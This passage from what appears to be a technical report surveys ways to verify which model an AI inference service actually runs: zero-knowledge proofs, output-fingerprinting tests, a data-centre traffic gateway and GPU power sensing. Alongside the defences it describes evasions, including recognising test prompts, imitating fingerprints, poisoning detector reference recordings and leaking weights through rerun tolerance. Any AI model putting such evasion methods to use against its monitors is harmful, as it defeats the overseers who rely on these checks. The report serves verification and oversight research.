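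A cryptographic proof would settle whether an undeclared adapter changed the output, which statistical tests leave open. If the commitment covers the base weights, adapters and scales, and the proof covers the whole calculation, any undeclared adapter that changes the output, however weak, makes it false to state that the committed model produced that output. An operator has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. As with attestation, the verifier still has to match the commitment to an approved model and the proof to the answer the user received.

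The overhead of cryptographic proofs comes from translating a neural network into a form that proof systems can handle, usually arithmetic on whole numbers. Additions and multiplications translate easily, but other operations need special treatment. Ong and colleagues say the translation can reduce the model's quality and prevents the use of fast inference engines such as vLLM.

Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM takes 986 seconds to generate a commitment and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ong and colleagues instead describe the 803 seconds as checking time. Another system, ZKTorch, needs about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter version.

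Liu puts the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times ordinary inference, but this range comes from a 2019 paper, so it isn't a measurement of current systems. If a server generates 50 tokens a second, 803 seconds per token would be about 40,000 times slower than ordinary inference, and ZKTorch's figure would be about 130,000 times slower.

These ratios assume a separate proof for every token. Proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would then take more than 18 days, and proving a sample of 300 such answers would take 15 years on one machine. A single forward pass over the finished answer gives the scores for all its tokens, so one larger proof could in principle replace thousands of small ones. If that proof also took 803 seconds, the 300 answers would take under three days. The larger proof would probably take longer than that, but the time needed to prove a random sample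 depends heavily on whether each token or each answer gets its own proof.

Current proofs about adapters mostly cover training. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which calls its system zkLoRA, presents a way to prove, without revealing the weights or data, that a developer followed the declared LoRA fine-tuning procedure. Jin and colleagues say the system is limited to LoRA because proofs require so much computation. Liu cites a later system that takes 16.8 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step and produces proofs of 4 to 6 MB. At that speed, proving a 400-step run would take just under two hours.

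Such a proof can connect an adapter to its training, but it doesn't show which requests used the adapter. Showing that would require a proof of inference that includes the adapter's BA terms. These terms add few multiplications to the base model's, so the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove the base model's inference.

Proving only some of a model's layers takes less computation than proving all of them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents sampled layer-by-layer proofs for models from GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters. Its authors work for TrueOpen, a company that intends to use the method in its own inference network. Sampling brings back the risk of missing a change confined to a few layers. If an operator proves 8 of a model's 80 layers, chosen at random after the model has answered, a steering vector that affects one layer has a 90 per cent chance of escaping the check.

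## Gathering evidence that does not rely on the operator's records

Recomputation and cryptographic proofs start from something the operator supplies, such as a saved request or a commitment to the weights. An overseer can also collect evidence independently by sending test prompts to the service, recording the data that enter and leave the data centre, or measuring the current the chips draw. Researchers designed these methods mostly to find a different model, an undeclared workload or a hidden training run, all of which are larger than an adapter.

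### Comparing samples of text

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model produced it. In a two-sample test, the tester collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the declared model, called the reference, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a rule for scoring how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same token. Then

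MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose every answer is one word. The reference says "blue" 80 per cent of the time and "grey" 20 per cent, while the service says each half the time. Two reference answers match 68 per cent of the time, two service answers match 50 per cent of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 50 per cent of the time. MMD² is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18. If the service ran the reference model, all three rates would be 0.68 and the expected result would be 0. Real samples vary by chance, so the tester compares the result with scores for pairs of samples that both came from the reference.

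With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) for four Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced a different distribution of outputs from the weights that Meta had released.

That result doesn't show that 11 companies had swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and warns that differences in inference software can produce false results. It also reports that the test detected quantization of a smaller model less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually only about 5 per cent. That is no better than guessing if the test allows 5 per cent false alarms.

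### Fingerprints from random choices

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often. Bruckner fingerprints a model by the distribution of its one-word answers to ten such questions, each asked in four languages. Because the answers are short, collecting about 326,000 of them from 165 models cost less than $35.

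To check a service, the tester repeats some of the questions and measures how far the answers are from the reference. The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. With all 40 combinations, the test at one threshold rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors (an equal error rate of 7.3 per cent). With 16 combinations and 240 queries, the equal error rate was 9.5 per cent. An overseer who used the full test at that first threshold on 1,000 honest services would get about 73 false alarms.

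Bruckner compared different models and providers but ran no controlled test of adapters. The distances suggest that a small adapter would be hard to detect. The same model at two providers had a median distance of 0.23, while Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from DeepSeek V3, was only 0.27 to 0.31 from the nearest DeepSeek models. Heavy training can also hide a model's origin. One NVIDIA model derived from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's.

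Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, address a harder case, in which a service sends only some requests to another model. Their system, IRIS, asks for random strings, such as 16 coin flips or eight digits:

1. The tester collects answers from the reference and from models that the operator might substitute.
2. A classifier learns to score how unusual an answer is for the reference. The tester counts any answer above a threshold as a "tell".
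3. IRIS uses these answers to calculate how many queries the audit needs, before the tester contacts the suspect service.
4. The tester sends that many queries and counts the tells.

If *a* is the share of tells from the reference, *q* the share from the substitute and *f* the share in the audit, the estimated share of requests that went to the substitute is

ε = (f − a) / (q − a)

With a = 5 per cent, q = 65 per cent and f = 23 per cent, the estimate is 0.18/0.60, or 30 per cent.

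In tests on 17 models with 80 queries per audit, when a substitute model answered 30 per cent of requests, IRIS detected it 85 per cent of the time. The detection rate fell to 30 per cent when the substitute answered only 10 per cent of requests. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7 per cent, but it was 56 per cent for one pair of models and still 39 per cent under a stricter version of the test.

These results also leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models because IRIS couldn't separate their answers well enough. Some of those pairs were closely related models within the Qwen3 or GPT-4 families, and a model with a small adapter is even more closely related to its base model.

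The main IRIS experiments cover different models, quantized copies and different providers, but not adapters. IRIS was good at detecting quantization in the larger models tested, and its detection rate for 4-bit copies of Qwen3 rose from 35 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 100 per cent at 4 billion. It also found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that sold the same open model, so an overseer looking for adapters would first have to rule out ordinary differences in how companies serve a model.

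### Allowing for honest differences

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test that tolerates many of these differences. The tester needs the declared model's weights, but only text from the service. Running the declared model over an answer shows how surprising each token was, how surprising the model would expect it to be, and how much that normally varies. The answer's score is

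z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance)

The tester then finds the single temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. This removes much of the effect of changes that apply to every answer, such as a different default temperature. Finally, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. The tester sets the threshold for that count by running the declared model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations that vary the temperature, system prompt, number format and repetition penalty. For short answers from one Qwen model, a service failed if more than 7 of 200 answers scored above 3.

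An audit took 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and two to eight minutes on a GPU. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. When another model answered 10 per cent of requests, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The previous release of the declared model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one setting, the test almost never detected it, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

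All the substitutes were other models, so API-TAIL's power against adapters is unknown. An adapter that slightly shifts every answer might resemble the batch-wide changes that the temperature step removes. But that step doesn't remove every such change. When an endpoint added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

### Tests that can detect small changes

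*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a service has changed since an earlier date. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie, or almost tie, as the model's first choice.

A token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature), so a low temperature magnifies small differences between scores. Suppose "blue" and "grey" are tied and an adapter raises the score for "blue" by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "blue" rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50 to 88 per cent. If "blue" had already been far ahead, the model would choose it every time at the low temperature, before and after the change.

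To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester later sends the same prompts again and compares the new answers with the earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 131 endpoints and on fine-tuned and pruned models (pruning removes some of a model's weights). The method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

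LoRA adapters are much harder to detect than full fine-tuning with the same number of training steps, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). This is probably because LoRA changes the weights less. By the paper's measure of distance, 256 steps of LoRA training moved a model about as far from the original as one step of full fine-tuning. The paper's detection method relies on token probabilities, which only some services reveal.

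Adapters can leave traces in a model's ordinary output. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports a classifier that identified the subject area of an adapter's training data from generated text alone in 23 of 36 cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42 to 86 per cent.

| Test | What the tester needs | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
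| Two-sample test | Answers from a reference | Altered models, including quantized ones, and commercial endpoints |
| Single-token fingerprints | Answers from a reference | Different models and providers |
| IRIS | Answers from a reference and likely substitutes | Different models, quantized copies and providers |
| API-TAIL | The declared model's weights | Different models |
| Border inputs | Earlier answers from the same service | Fine-tuned and pruned models, and commercial endpoints |
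| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities, now and earlier | LoRA and full fine-tuning, and commercial endpoints |

The last two tests can't reveal an adapter that was already active when the tester took the first measurement.

### What returned text cannot settle

A positive result doesn't show what caused it, because an adapter, a quantized cache or a new system prompt could each produce the same alarm. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone changed it deliberately.

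A negative result applies only to the tester's own requests, which is a serious weakness when a server can choose a different adapter for each request. On the hypothetical day described earlier, one request carried a steering vector at 16:05, and no test sent by another user could have detected it. A service may also switch configurations from hour to hour, so testers should spread their queries over time and across several accounts.

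A dishonest operator could recognise test prompts and use the approved model only for those. Zhang and colleagues suggest making this harder by asking for a random string at the start of an ordinary task. In one experiment, a filter that looked for bare strings of bits missed every string placed inside a line of a device log, and those strings still identified the model. Operators can also train a model to imitate a known fingerprint.

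The choice of questions also affects which changes a fingerprint can detect. An adapter that removes refusals might hardly affect which random numbers a model tends to produce. An overseer who is worried about refusals should test them directly and use fingerprints as additional evidence.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

A text test covers only the tester's own requests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a secure gateway that would cover everyone's, by hashing all data that enter or leave a data centre. It would work as follows:

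1. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic and sends it through the gateway. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message. It uses random values to which both the operator and the verifier contribute, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing.
3. The gateway hashes the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can check the other's equipment.
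4. The operator stores the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the declared work is run again.

If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record. The paper's upper estimate for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs is 1,260 petabytes of stored traffic a year. Hard drives to hold that traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The gateway is still a design, and nobody has tested a working device.

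An adapter downloaded from Hugging Face would cross the boundary, so the verifier would have hashes of the download, but each would cover a group of packets rather than the whole file. To match the adapter to a manifest, the operator would have to produce the packets, reassemble the file and hash it. If the download was still encrypted when it passed the gateway, the operator would also need the session key. The gateway would also capture a steering vector sent in a request, or a weight patch sent from a trainer in another data centre.

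The gateway would miss an operator merging two stored models, training an adapter on site or sending new weights between machines in the same building, because nothing crosses the boundary. It would also miss files already there when monitoring began, so the overseer would need an inventory at the start. The paper suggests adding taps to the internal network, which could capture an update sent between machines but not one that a trainer passes to an engine on the same accelerator.

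If a change is made inside the data centre, the captured traffic shows only its effect on the answers that leave. The verifier has to rerun the declared work and use a test such as DiFR to check whether it could have produced those answers, so a small adapter could still go undetected. But the gateway would make such checks more reliable, because the operator could not leave a request out of the sample or replace an answer afterwards.

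The design also does not limit data hidden in incoming prompts. An operator's accomplice could send a 16 KiB adapter in pieces, disguised as ordinary text or images. The hashes would cover every piece, but an inspector who read the requests might not recognise the adapter.

Information can leak out in a similar way. Because honest reruns differ slightly, the verifier must tolerate small deviations, and the operator could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second. At that rate, a secretly trained adapter of 414 MB, the size calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, could be leaked in about 83 seconds. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage.

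### Measuring the current that a chip draws

A power sensor can monitor work that never crosses the data centre's boundary. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes clamping a sensor to the auxiliary power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The sensor took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The AI work used a small model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. The prohibited activity was training, sometimes disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once.

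The detector learned only from recordings of declared work. It scored each five-second window by how much it differed from that work, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores exceeded a threshold. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training. On a day set aside for testing, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

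The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time, so the results are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference.

An operator could also sabotage the recordings that the detector learns from. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The detector then missed every window of one run in which training was hidden alongside inference, and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings and regularly test the detector with hidden training of their own.

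The study distinguishes training from declared inference. It includes LoRA only as a type of training, so it didn't test whether the current can distinguish two adapters on one base model. It seems doubtful that it could, because two adapters with the same rank and placement require the same operations on different numbers. The same is true of a merged model and its parents. A steering vector may also be hard to detect, since it adds almost no arithmetic. Switching on a separate adapter might be easier to detect, since it slowed token generation by 24 per cent in the test of Scale-QLoRA described earlier. An inspector could test this by recording the current of the same server with and without the adapter.

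An alarm also doesn't show what the chip was doing. The detector was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged training runs that discarded every update. A server with many models would need reference recordings of each kind of declared work. Kimpson didn't test clusters.

Power measurement could still help to trace the origin of a new adapter or weight update, because someone usually has to train it. If the overseer monitors every chip in the building, an alarm might lead to the trainer. However, small LoRA jobs may be the hardest training to catch. Kimpson cites two earlier detectors that did worse against LoRA training diluted to avoid detection. The first detector's success rate fell to 43 per cent, and the second's fell to between 48 and 88 per cent. A further test for individual weight updates restored the second detector's rate to at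 least 98 per cent. Kimpson's own recordings don't include diluted LoRA training.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table assumes that the gateway works as designed and that the overseer has a reliable reference for each test.

| Evidence | Adapter | Merge | Runtime update | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text compared with a reference | May show a difference in requests that use it | May show that the declared model isn't answering | May show a difference after the update | May show a difference in steered requests |
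| Text compared with earlier text | May show that someone added it for all users | May show that it replaced the earlier model | May place the update between two tests | May show that someone switched it on for all users |
| Traffic across the boundary | Can identify one that arrives openly, but not one made inside | Can identify a merged file that arrives openly, but not a merge made inside | Can identify weights from an outside trainer, but not from one inside | Can identify one in a user's request, but not one made inside |
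| Supply current | May reveal training on a monitored chip, but not which adapter is in use | Unlikely to show it | May reveal the training behind it | Unlikely to show it |
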